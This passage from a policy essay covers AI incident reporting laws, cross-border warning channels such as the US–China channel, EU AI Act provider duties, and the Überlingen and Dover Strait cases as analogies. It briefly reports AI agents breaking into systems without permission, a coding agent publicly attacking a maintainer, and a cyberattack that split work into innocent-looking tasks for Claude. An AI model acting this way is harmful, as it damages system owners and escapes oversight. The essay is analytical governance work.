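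Developers also worry about legal exposure. An early report is a written statement that the company's product may have done something dangerous, made before the company knows all the facts. In Illinois the developer must send it to the attorney general, the only official who can sue the developer for breaking the Act. New York and Illinois limit the exposure somewhat by not allowing private lawsuits under their Acts, but an injured person could still sue under other law. If the duty to report were broad and the law were vague about what triggers it, a company would consult its lawyers about nearly every odd log entry.

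A company can at least tell whether a numerical threshold has been met, even a high one. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that SB 53's figures are clear trigger points, which they contrast with the EU's category of infringed fundamental-rights rules. A developer can't apply that category until somebody has listed all the relevant obligations, decided what infringes each one, and worked out what an infringement would look like in the developer's data.

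Gomez and colleagues' main criticism is that most triggers in both laws require confirmed harm, which the developer often can't see. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft the same day, but any injury happens later, when the model runs on computers the developer doesn't control. Under SB 53 the theft becomes reportable only once someone has died or been hurt, which is too late for a warning to prevent that harm. (They quote a slightly wider version that includes property damage, but it comes from the Act's section on whistleblowers.) They identify the deception trigger as the only one in either law that doesn't require confirmed harm.

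The laws also cover accumulated harm poorly. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a "single incident", so a hundred small intrusions with a common cause aren't counted together. Fernández Ashman and colleagues make a similar point about the draft European guidelines. They cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split its work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude. No single task would clearly have been reportable under the draft.

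The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance offer a middle course. Gomez and colleagues list several measurable criteria that a firm weighs under these rules, including whether an incident affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts longer than 24 hours, reaches two or more member states or costs more than €100,000. The firm must also combine incidents that share a root cause. An AI law could use the number of outside organisations affected as a similar criterion, and OpenAI's 100 notices might then have been combined into one report.

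US aviation collects reports of near misses without frightening the people who make them. According to a 2024 review by Convergence Analysis, a research group, anyone in the industry can report in confidence to NASA, which doesn't enforce the rules, and they usually receive limited immunity. The review credits the scheme with a large fall in the fatality rate, which may be too generous, since other things about flying changed as well. Its proposal for AI is still attractive. In Illinois, by contrast, the report goes straight to the person who can sue.

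Triggers can also be too broad to be useful. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of serious mental distress. A rule that required a report whenever such users existed would produce one every week, and officials would soon stop reading them. Gomez and colleagues instead propose requiring a report when the rate, severity or distribution of such harm changes abnormally.

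For sudden events, they would escalate before harm is confirmed if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single body can see both the danger and its results. The Medicare breach clearly meets the last condition but probably not the one about severe harm, so even a carefully designed broad trigger might have left the case unreported.

This result is reasonable for a regulator, which has no urgent need to hear about an intrusion into a database of aggregate statistics, but bad for the database's owner, who had an open flaw to repair. Much of the argument for narrow triggers concerns the regulator's workload. That argument is much weaker for reports to the affected organisation, which gets one message about its own computers. A law could keep a high threshold for reports to the authorities and still require a developer to notify a system's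 owner whenever the developer's model has probably entered that system without permission, whether or not anyone has proved harm.

The worry about legal exposure would remain, and might grow, since the owner is the person most likely to sue. Legislators could specify that such a notice doesn't count as an admission of fault. The owner would lose a little evidence but would learn of the intrusion in time to respond.

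## How do governments pass AI safety concerns to one another?

Even when a law requires a developer to report an AI incident, the report usually goes to one government, and other affected countries depend on that government to tell them. Governments have channels for discussing AI, but they built most of them to exchange research or help with police work, and few require a government that receives a warning to act on it.

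### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that they could upload a photo of a real person and have Grok undress that person in the picture. Grok also worked inside xAI's social network, X. It made sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent. At the peak it produced about 6,700 of these images an hour, according to a count that Gomez and colleagues cite.

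No government needed another to tell it about this, because the images were public. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, an opinion article on an American law and policy site, lists how authorities responded. The main steps came in this order:

| Authority | Step | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry (2 January 2026) | Demanded a report on compliance | X's cooperation in India, by threatening its legal protection for users' posts |
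| European Commission (8 January) | Ordered X to preserve internal documents about Grok | Evidence, and later fines under EU law |
| Indonesia and Malaysia (10 and 11 January) | Blocked Grok | Blocking on their own territory |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator (12 January) | Opened an investigation | Information, fines and, through a court, blocking in Britain |
| California's attorney general (16 January) | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | Whatever a court would order under state law |
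| Paris prosecutors (3 February) | Searched X's offices, after widening an existing inquiry | Evidence held in France |

Brazil's chief prosecutor also gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action. American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, and 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" tools, but neither group could enforce its request.

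xAI responded by blocking such images in the places where they were illegal, so users elsewhere could carry on. Just Security concludes that nobody could have stopped the images without effective multilateral coordination. That goes a little too far, since xAI could have switched the feature off worldwide on any day, and a government with enough leverage over the company might have made it do so. But the article is right that each authority's power ended at its own border.

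The regulators needed many of the same facts, such as what xAI's staff knew about the images of children and when they knew it. Just Security mentions no authority that passed its findings to another, though Europol, the EU's police agency, helped with the Paris search. Ofcom is allowed, but not required, to share information with foreign regulators on a list that ministers approve. Sharing findings would have saved the investigators some work, but it would not have given Indonesia any power over a company in California.

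### What the existing channels oblige governments to do

AI safety and security institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, the US, the EU and six other members founded an international network of them, which they renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a year later. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, says the institutes work together on benchmarks, evaluations and joint testing, and have agreements with developers that give them access other public bodies lack. So they employ people who can judge a technical warning and who know their counterparts abroad. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal roles in responding to a crisis as well.

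Individual institutes also have agreements with each other. In April 2024 Britain and the US agreed to test models together, exchange staff and share information about models' capabilities and risks. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release. If the British institute found in such a test that a model tended to break out of its test environment, it could tell its American colleagues the same afternoon. They might well acknowledge the message, but they would have no duty to stop the model, warn anyone else or report back.

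A warning between institutes might also fail to reach the agency that needs it in the receiving country. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the Medicare breach four days after the portal went offline. If a foreign institute had warned the Australian institute in August, its staff would have had to find the right people at Services Australia themselves.

The EU's AI Act creates stronger duties. Each member state names a single point of contact. If a national authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the rules beyond the authority's own country, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. If it restricts the system and nobody objects within three months, the other countries' authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. The chance to object probably helped make this duty acceptable.

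The procedure may work less smoothly than its text suggests. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that national regulators differ in structure, capacity and approach. Officials told him that the contact points and stronger EU-level coordination were key, but that there was no quick solution. The duty also applies only among member states, so a warning from Australia would not trigger it.

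Police forces have an older channel under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty whose members each keep a contact point open around the clock to help with one another's investigations. Just Security points out that only members can use this channel, and only for law enforcement. The Australian Federal Police never opened an investigation into the Medicare breach, so they had no case to use it for.

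### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to create a channel specifically for AI incidents. Their negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations a few days earlier, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on the channel in the preparatory meetings.

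The United States and China made their public commitment in a single sentence, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. On 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government published nearly the same sentence the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI". The two sides also set up a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. Its next exchange is due "by November" according to the American text and "in November" according to the Chinese text.

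According to InfoCom, neither the US nor China said when their communication channel for AI incidents would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would tell the other. A detailed agreement was unlikely because Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, Bessent said in a November speech that the United States and China were setting up a channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on 12 November that they were still developing it.

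Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. According to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, the meeting was meant to advance the dialogue. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement included this agreement. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own November exchange or whether the channel has opened. Either government could also use the channel without telling the public.

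The first people to know about an AI incident usually work for a company. This makes the channel different from the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis, to which commentators often compare it, because those two governments controlled their own missiles and knew where they were. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The US has no general federal requirement of this kind. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese university's server, the US government would probably depend on OpenAI to report it voluntarily, and OpenAI might find it quicker to contact the university directly.

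The experts VOA interviewed expect different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Many of the intrusions behind OpenAI's 100 or so notices would meet Triolo's threshold, but probably none of those made public would meet Chan's. Chan's threshold seems more practical for a line of communication between two rival governments, as long as companies warn the owners of less important systems directly.

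The channel could help most when an accident looks like an attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A Chinese ministry that found an American AI agent on its servers might well assume that the US government had sent it. An early message from Washington explaining the accident could prevent a dangerous response. But a government that had sent the agent deliberately might send the same message. The explanation would be more convincing if it arrived before the ministry noticed anything and contained details the ministry could check in its own logs. Some of those details might be sensitive, and Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

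### Which incidents should other governments hear about?

A channel needs a rule for what to send through it. Gomez and colleagues propose one, based on regulation as it stood in April 2026 and on practice in fields such as finance and public health. They began with 27 candidate criteria and kept eight, which an assessor applies in order:

1. **AI causation:** did AI help to cause the incident, and how certain is that?
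2. **Scope:** does existing law exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. **Pattern:** does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. **Harm:** what kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
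6. **Spread:** does containing it require countries to work together?
7. **Irreversibility:** does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The assessor then chooses one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response. An incident qualifies if it meets the third criterion, even without confirmed harm, or if severe harm is spreading across borders. "Alert" means governments should share information or offer help, and covers near misses and cross-border incidents with less severe harm. "Discard" means no international response is needed.

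Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage with Claude by a group linked to China | Escalate |
| The Grok images | Escalate |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Russian-funded influence campaigns that used AI to write fake news | Escalate |
| Russian-linked websites that planted disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate |
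| An exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| An alleged ricin plot in India, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| Reported Israeli use of AI to identify military targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's failure to warn police about a user who later attacked a school | Discard |

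Gomez and colleagues conclude that the framework works reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role is clear. The evidence for this is thin because they chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and gave the ratings themselves. When they write that the framework "correctly" caught an incident, they mean the result matched their own view. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and suggest exercises with a wider group. The ten cases were also all prominent, so they can't show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm among thousands of minor incidents.

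The Grok rating shows how much depends on judgement. The images reached level 3 on the severity scale in several categories of harm but went no higher in any of them, and the framework has no way to add categories together. Under its published rules, level 3 harm that crosses borders should lead to an alert. Elsewhere in the paper, Gomez and colleagues put the images as a group at level 4 or 5, and they rated the case "escalate". That seems sensible for Grok, but two governments applying the rules separately could easily disagree.

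The school attack, in Tumbler Ridge, did not meet the first criterion because Gomez and colleagues saw OpenAI's system as a possible way to detect the danger, not as a cause of it. Under the framework, then, a credible warning that a company never passed on needs no international response, even though it would have had to go from California to the Canadian police. This isn't exactly a mistake, because the framework is for incidents in which AI does harm. But a government that used it as its only filter would screen out dangers that a developer sees but its system didn't cause. The press has since reported that ChatGPT gave the attacker advice. If that is accurate, an assessor might now find that the case meets the first criterion, though only after the attack.

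The rating of the Medicare breach would depend on how the assessor reads the third criterion. The case goes straight to "escalate" if an agent breaking into a foreign government's portal counts as a loss of developer control; otherwise it is an alert at most, because the harm was low. Gomez and colleagues rated the coding agent an alert, which suggests that they read the criterion fairly narrowly. They also left out how long an incident went undetected, reasoning that this describes the monitoring and not the incident. In the Medicare case, however, the long delay before detection was a good reason to ask where else the agent had been.

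Developers cannot supply all the information that the criteria require. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, which even pooled data from developers would not have revealed. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado therefore recommend agreeing in advance how to bring in the institutions that already track such campaigns. They also stress that triggers are useless until the people applying them share definitions and can see the relevant data.

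### Plans made before a crisis

A May 2026 report by The Future Society argues that existing mechanisms for sharing and responding to AI risks across borders are inadequate. It proposes six pillars for better ones, according to *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Governments, international bodies and developers would detect, prepare for and respond to incidents together, using infrastructure spread across several countries. The Future Society's *International AI governance* lists common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning and coordinated response among its aims. In October, The Future Society added that governments need to detect and respond to incidents quickly at home as well as warn each other, according to its *Research and insights* page. This fits Triolo's point about the US and China, because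 a government can only pass on warnings it has received.

Just Security has a more specific proposal, in which the safety institutes of Britain, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, together with China, would commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border. Separate agreements would require other governments to respond as far as their own laws allow, and would set a minimum response that every signatory could manage.

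In the Grok case, the 48-hour exchange would have changed little, because everyone already knew about the problem. Requiring a minimum response might have changed more, for example if every signatory had to demand that a company suspend such a feature during an investigation. The US, where xAI is based, would have been the most useful signatory but was among the least likely to agree.

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will accept such duties in normal times. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, so they want officials to draft agreements now and keep them ready. Their model is a US-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. It was drafted years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016. A dormant AI agreement would already contain the main obligations and wording, with separate modules that governments could match to the crisis.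 Officials would also set up diplomatic back-channels, and the safety institutes would get their crisis roles in advance.

Some of Chatham House's proposals need no treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents. These proposals seem the easiest to carry out, because each organisation could start within its existing mandate.

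Wilkinson and colleagues recognise that a crisis may not produce cooperation. They argue that the 2008 financial crisis did produce it, partly because the crisis hurt all the major powers and institutions already existed to respond. Covid-19 produced much less, because governments disputed its origin and blamed each other. An intrusion by an American company's agent into a foreign ministry could easily lead to similar disputes, although American agencies have also received OpenAI's notices. But the US and China agreed to their channel without a disaster on the scale of 2008. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the limited results of their September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support for now.

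Sovereignty is a serious obstacle to any duty to act on another government's warning, because a foreign government's finding would then bind domestic officials. The EU's members accept this among themselves, but they already share laws and a court. Trump has said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. By early November, 30 countries and the EU had endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, but The Future Society was still urging governments to begin by agreeing on verifiable rules. A duty only to warn is much less demanding, since the receiving government remains free to do nothing.

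Secrecy is also a stronger objection to a treaty limiting what developers may build than to warnings about intrusions. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. That is a problem for such a treaty, but a warning need only include times, addresses and a description of what the agent did. Even so, an intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it learned of an incident, or may prefer to keep quiet about a flaw it could use itself.

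Rivalry makes it harder for governments to share safety concerns, because a government that admits an accident gives its competitor something to use against it. But rivalry cannot explain the Medicare case, since Australia and the US are close allies whose intelligence agencies work together every day. Services Australia still learned of the breach from a company's email to a public inbox. Allies could agree on a procedure for such warnings without waiting for the US and China to agree on one.

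## Does handing over the work also hand over the responsibility?

A government might still be responsible for AI incidents that another government had agreed to handle on its behalf, though it would probably assume that it wasn't. Germany made a similar assumption about part of its airspace, which Swiss controllers managed. After two aircraft collided there in 2002, a court decided that Germany was still responsible.

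### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen, a town in southern Germany near the Swiss border. All 71 people on board died, many of them children. Both aircraft were being handled by controllers in Zurich who worked for Skyguide, a company that belongs almost entirely to the Swiss state.

Germany's accident investigators published their final report in May 2004, and FlightGlobal quotes the immediate causes they gave. Air traffic control did not notice in time that the planes were getting too close, and the Russian crew followed an instruction from the ground to descend even after their own collision-avoidance system had told them to climb. The DHL crew obeyed their system's instruction to descend, so both planes were descending at the same time.

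One controller was doing a job that needed at least two. Skyguide had taken a system that warns of conflicts out of service for maintenance, and the main telephone lines were down. German controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own radar and tried to call Zurich, but couldn't get through. The investigators criticised Skyguide's training and safety management more than they criticised the controller. They also found that international rules were ambiguous about how pilots should respond to an alert from the collision-avoidance system.

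None of these causes concerns the legal basis for Skyguide's work in Germany. Even with a valid treaty, there would have been only one controller in the room. The investigators were trying to explain the collision, but the court had to decide who owed the airline compensation.

### Why the court held Germany liable

Bashkirian Airlines, which owned the Russian plane, sued Germany for €2.6 million. It also wanted Germany to release it from the claims of third parties, such as the victims' families. According to AviationPros, Germany replied that the Swiss controllers should be liable because they had been guiding the plane. On 27 July 2006 the court in Konstanz found for the airline but did not yet set an amount.

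The court started from the premise that securing German airspace was a sovereign task of the state. The German state of Baden-Württemberg later set out the rule for transferring such a task abroad in a motion on the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 87d)* (2009), a proposed constitutional amendment. Under the constitution as it then stood, only an intergovernmental body could perform air traffic control across a border, unless Germany transferred the task by treaty. Germany had no such treaty with Switzerland, the newspaper taz reported at the time of the ruling. Under that rule, an operational arrangement between control centres, such as a letter of agreement, could not replace a treaty.

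The court concluded that the task had "never been effectively transferred to Switzerland", as translated in DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006), so in law the controllers in Zurich had been doing Germany's job. Business Recorder quotes the court's conclusion that Germany therefore could not tell the airline to claim from Skyguide instead.

The court objected to the way Germany had transferred responsibility, not to all such transfers. With a valid treaty, Germany and Switzerland could have settled who would compensate the victims of a mistake, although Germany would still have had to supervise whoever ran the service.

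Germany appealed, and the appeal was still waiting for a hearing in September 2008, according to Expatica (2008). The airline and the German government settled the case in late 2013, before the appeal court had decided the legal questions, so the ruling is the view of one lower court.

Germany changed its constitution in July 2009. The government's bill (Bundestag, 2009) was meant to let foreign organisations perform air traffic control in Germany and to bring German law into line with European plans for a single airspace. A companion bill set the conditions for those organisations. The Konstanz court's ruling may not have caused the change, because the European plans might have led to it anyway. Either way, Swiss controllers had been directing air traffic in Germany for years before German law clearly allowed it.

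Germany's president had earlier refused to sign a law connected with selling shares in its air traffic control company. According to another Bundestag paper, he refused because the federal government must keep lasting influence over whoever performs a sovereign task. This principle seems sound outside constitutional law too. Holding a body accountable for work it can't inspect or correct does little good, and Germany probably had little say in how many controllers Skyguide had on duty at night.

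### Doing the work, answering for it and paying

Three things that people call "responsibility" came apart after the collision. Skyguide did the work. Germany was accountable for it, meaning that it had to answer for how well Skyguide did it. And several bodies paid, or faced orders to pay, in proceedings that lasted more than a decade:

| Decision or settlement | Who bore the consequences | For what |
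|---|---|---|
| Settlements from 2003 | Skyguide | Compensation for victims' families |
| Konstanz court, 2006 | Germany | The airline's losses |
| Bülach court, Switzerland, 2007 | Four Skyguide employees | Negligent homicide |
| Konstanz court, 2008 | Skyguide's insurer, which lost its claim against the airline | The insurer had blamed the Russian pilot |
| Barcelona appeal court, 2012 | Honeywell and ACSS, makers of the collision-avoidance system | Deaths of passengers |

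Skyguide's early settlements included $100,000 to $300,000 for each of the families of 12 aircrew, according to a German newspaper report relayed by Expatica (2003). Skyguide had done the work, and it paid these families without waiting for a court to decide whose task it had been. Other relatives wanted more than Skyguide offered, but the Swiss Federal Court found its offers appropriate, Swissinfo reported.

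The Barcelona judges held the two manufacturers solely and fully liable, partly because the pilots' manual for the system was inadequate. They raised the award from about $10.5 million to $66.5 million. Their ruling is hard to reconcile with the Konstanz ruling if only one body can be responsible for an accident. In *The Überlingen Case*, a presentation at the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, Starrantino and Finocchiaro (2012) attribute such differences to the different parties and legal grounds in each case. A written agreement between Germany and Skyguide about liability would not have stopped passengers' families from suing an American manufacturer in Spain.

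The Swiss criminal court gave three managers suspended one-year prison sentences and a fourth employee a suspended fine, because they had failed to correct safety problems that they knew about and could have corrected. It acquitted four others. By then the controller who had been on duty was dead, killed in 2004 by a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision.

### When a company becomes the provider of someone else's system

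Under the EU's AI Act, responsibility can move more easily than it did in Konstanz. If a company makes certain changes to a high-risk AI system that somebody else built, Article 25 makes the company its provider. The company then has to assess whether the system complies with the Act, monitor it in use and report serious incidents. The high-risk rules have been postponed and will begin to apply from December 2027.

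Suppose a Danish recruitment agency buys software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use, from a Dutch developer. The agency starts as a deployer, a company that uses the system. It becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the software, though a contract between the two companies may allocate the duties differently. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the software, which means making a change that the developer had not planned for in its original assessment and that either affects the software's compliance or alters its purpose. Retraining the software to score video interviews would probably count, but changing the colour of the menu would not.

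The agency can become a provider without changing any code. If it takes a general chatbot that was not meant for hiring and sets it up to rank job applicants, it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and made it a high-risk system.

In each of these cases, the original developer stops being the provider of the agency's version but remains the provider of the copies it sold to others. It must cooperate closely with the agency and supply the information, technical access and other help that the agency can reasonably expect. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An agency that ignores this condition takes on all of a provider's duties. This may be fair to the developer, but it doesn't protect the job applicants, because the agency may lack the documents it needs to fulfil those duties.

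Article 25 requires the old provider to help the new one, but not the reverse. Suppose the agency finds that its version rejects nearly all applicants over 60 because of a fault in a part it never changed. If this is a serious incident, the agency must report it to the Danish authorities. As a deployer, it would have had to tell the Dutch developer first. Now that it is the provider, Article 25 doesn't require it to tell the developer about the fault, although the developer's other customers may have the same fault in their systems.

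The Act expects companies to arrange some of this between themselves. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing what information and access the provider will get. Suppliers who publish their components under a free, open-source licence are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. It is unclear how the developer of such a model could make a written agreement with a company that simply downloaded it.

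None of this settles who compensates people for harm. A separate EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer, so the company that is accountable will often also be the one that pays. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for things like injury, damaged property and lost data. A rejected job applicant would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination. An organisation whose server an agent had broken into would also need to claim under other law.

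### The threshold for modified models

Article 25 concerns high-risk systems. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

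As an indication of when this happens, the Commission uses computing power. If *C* is the number of computing operations used to train the original model and *m* the number used to modify it, the modifier becomes a provider when

*m* > *C*/3.

If a modifier does not know *C* and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace *C* with a fixed number. For a model with systemic risk, this is 10²⁵, the training compute above which the Act presumes that a model belongs in that class. For any other general-purpose model, it is 10²³. The figures for *C* in the first three rows below are invented.

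| Original model | *C* | The modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose model | 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Large model without systemic risk | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Model with systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Model with systemic risk, compute unknown | 10²⁵ (substitute) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Other model, compute unknown | 10²³ (substitute) | 3.3 × 10²² |

Few people who modify the largest models will come close to these numbers. If a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million processor-hours and cost about $14 million. A company that adapts the same model to its own documents with 10²² operations would spend about $14,000 and use a thousandth of the threshold.

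A company that spends 5 × 10²⁴ operations on the third model in the table stays below the threshold if it knows the original compute. If it doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold falls to the substitute figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ and the company becomes a provider. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore cause its customers to become providers, which gives them a good reason to ask for the figure.

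Compute is a convenient measure because a company can calculate it before starting work. But it is a poor measure of danger, since removing much of a model's safety training takes very little compute. Someone could spend a few hundred dollars making a powerful model willing to help with cyberattacks and remain far below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative and the guidelines don't bind the courts, so the Commission could still argue that this changes the model's systemic risk significantly. But a modifier who had relied on the threshold would have a decent defense.

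A modifier that becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk needs to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the modified model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A modifier below the threshold for becoming a provider has none of these duties, though it may have others if it builds a high-risk system. The original developer keeps its duties for its own model but may not know that the modified version exists.

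California's SB 53 places duties on whoever has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It counts the compute used for the original training and for any later changes that "the developer" makes to an earlier model. It is unclear whether a company that slightly modifies someone else's frontier model has trained one. If it has, a $14,000 project could bring a duty to report critical safety incidents, which the legislators probably didn't intend.

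### Open release, hosting, sale and withdrawal

A developer can also give up control of a model that nobody has modified. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machines. The AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. Developers of open-source models with systemic risk must still track and report serious incidents.

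Developers of open models have far fewer ways to find out about incidents. The developer of a closed model can search its own logs, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, and can stop an agent that misbehaves. After an open release, the logs belong to whoever runs the copy. The Code of Practice therefore suggests other sources, such as press and police reports, research papers and messages from users. These could reveal a public scandal, but probably not a quiet intrusion like the one at Medicare. The developer remains accountable, much like Germany in 2002, but has even less influence than Germany had over the people doing the work.

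Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository remains the provider. The same reasoning should apply when a cloud company runs the model for paying customers under the developer's name. The developer would then have to report serious incidents, even though the cloud company may hold the only logs that show, for example, an agent breaking into a stranger's server. A contract between the two companies can require the cloud company to pass on what it sees, but if the model was openly released, they may never have been in contact.

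A developer can also shift the duty by clearly excluding the EU from the distribution and use of its model. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. It would have to document a model it didn't train, without the developer's help.

The effect of a sale depends on what the buyer gets. If it buys the whole company, the developer continues to exist as a legal person and normally keeps its duties. In California, its exposure to fines may grow, because the $500 million revenue test includes affiliated companies. A small developer can therefore count as a large one from the day a technology company with enough revenue buys it.

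A buyer that takes only the model is in a less certain position. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The definition doesn't mention a sale. A buyer that relaunched the model under its own brand might well count as the provider, but its responsibility for incidents that happened before the sale and came to light afterwards would still be open to argument. California's definition depends on training, so a buyer that has never trained a frontier model appears to fall outside it. New York's legislature addressed this case in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, before the state rewrote the law to follow California's. Under that version, a buyer that acquired all the intellectual property rights in a model would have become its developer.

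Voluntary promises are even easier to lose in a sale. OpenAI promised Canada direct contacts for its police, and it set its framework for reporting misalignment as its own policy. Unless the contract of sale included these commitments, a company that bought one of OpenAI's models would have no obvious duty to keep them, and the police might not learn that their contacts were gone until they called.

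Someone may still need to deal with old incidents after a developer withdraws a system. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that takes a high-risk system off the market must keep its technical documentation for ten years from the date it first placed the system on the market, and EU countries must decide how their authorities can get the documents if the company goes bankrupt or closes. The developer must also monitor the system throughout its lifetime, which can last well beyond the end of sales if customers keep using it. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act gives no date on which the duty to report incidents ends.

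The logs may disappear much sooner than the documentation. Providers of high-risk systems must keep automatically generated logs for a suitable period of at least six months. For the research agents of 2026, keeping logs for six months would have been enough to investigate the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found within 54 days, but not a case that came to light after a year.

Withdrawal also works only for models the developer still controls. Anthropic could withdraw two models from all users in June 2026 because customers had no copies. The developer of an open model can delete it from a repository and ask people to stop using it, but the copies already on other people's machines will keep running.

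## Why do informal handoffs fail?

After the Überlingen collision, a court had to decide who was responsible for controlling that part of the sky. In the Dover Strait, the narrowest part of the English Channel, Britain and France had already divided the water between them, and each country ran rescues on its own side of the line. But small boats carrying migrants kept crossing the line, and the two coastguards handed over responsibility for them using phone calls, emailed spreadsheets and habits they had developed on the job. On 24 November 2021, more than 30 people died after a boat sank during such a handoff.

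Two British bodies investigated. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation into the flooding and partial sinking* (2023) reconstructs the night almost minute by minute. The independent Cranston Inquiry (2026), set up by the government, also examined why the coastguard stopped looking. Neither had access to French evidence, and a French criminal investigation was still open in February 2026, so it is still not known why French officials acted as they did that night.

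International rescue rules existed. The main treaty on safety at sea requires a ship that hears a Mayday relay (a coastguard's broadcast on behalf of someone in distress) to help if it reasonably can. An international manual tells coastguards how to grade emergencies and plan searches, and a 2018 Anglo-French plan covered cooperation in the Channel. The accident investigators found that the British rescue system met all its international requirements. The failures were in working practice: how soon one station told the other about a boat, how it asked for a ship, and how staff decided that a boat was safe.

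### The night of the sinking

Coastguard staff in Dover called the boat incident Charlie. Times are in GMT.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
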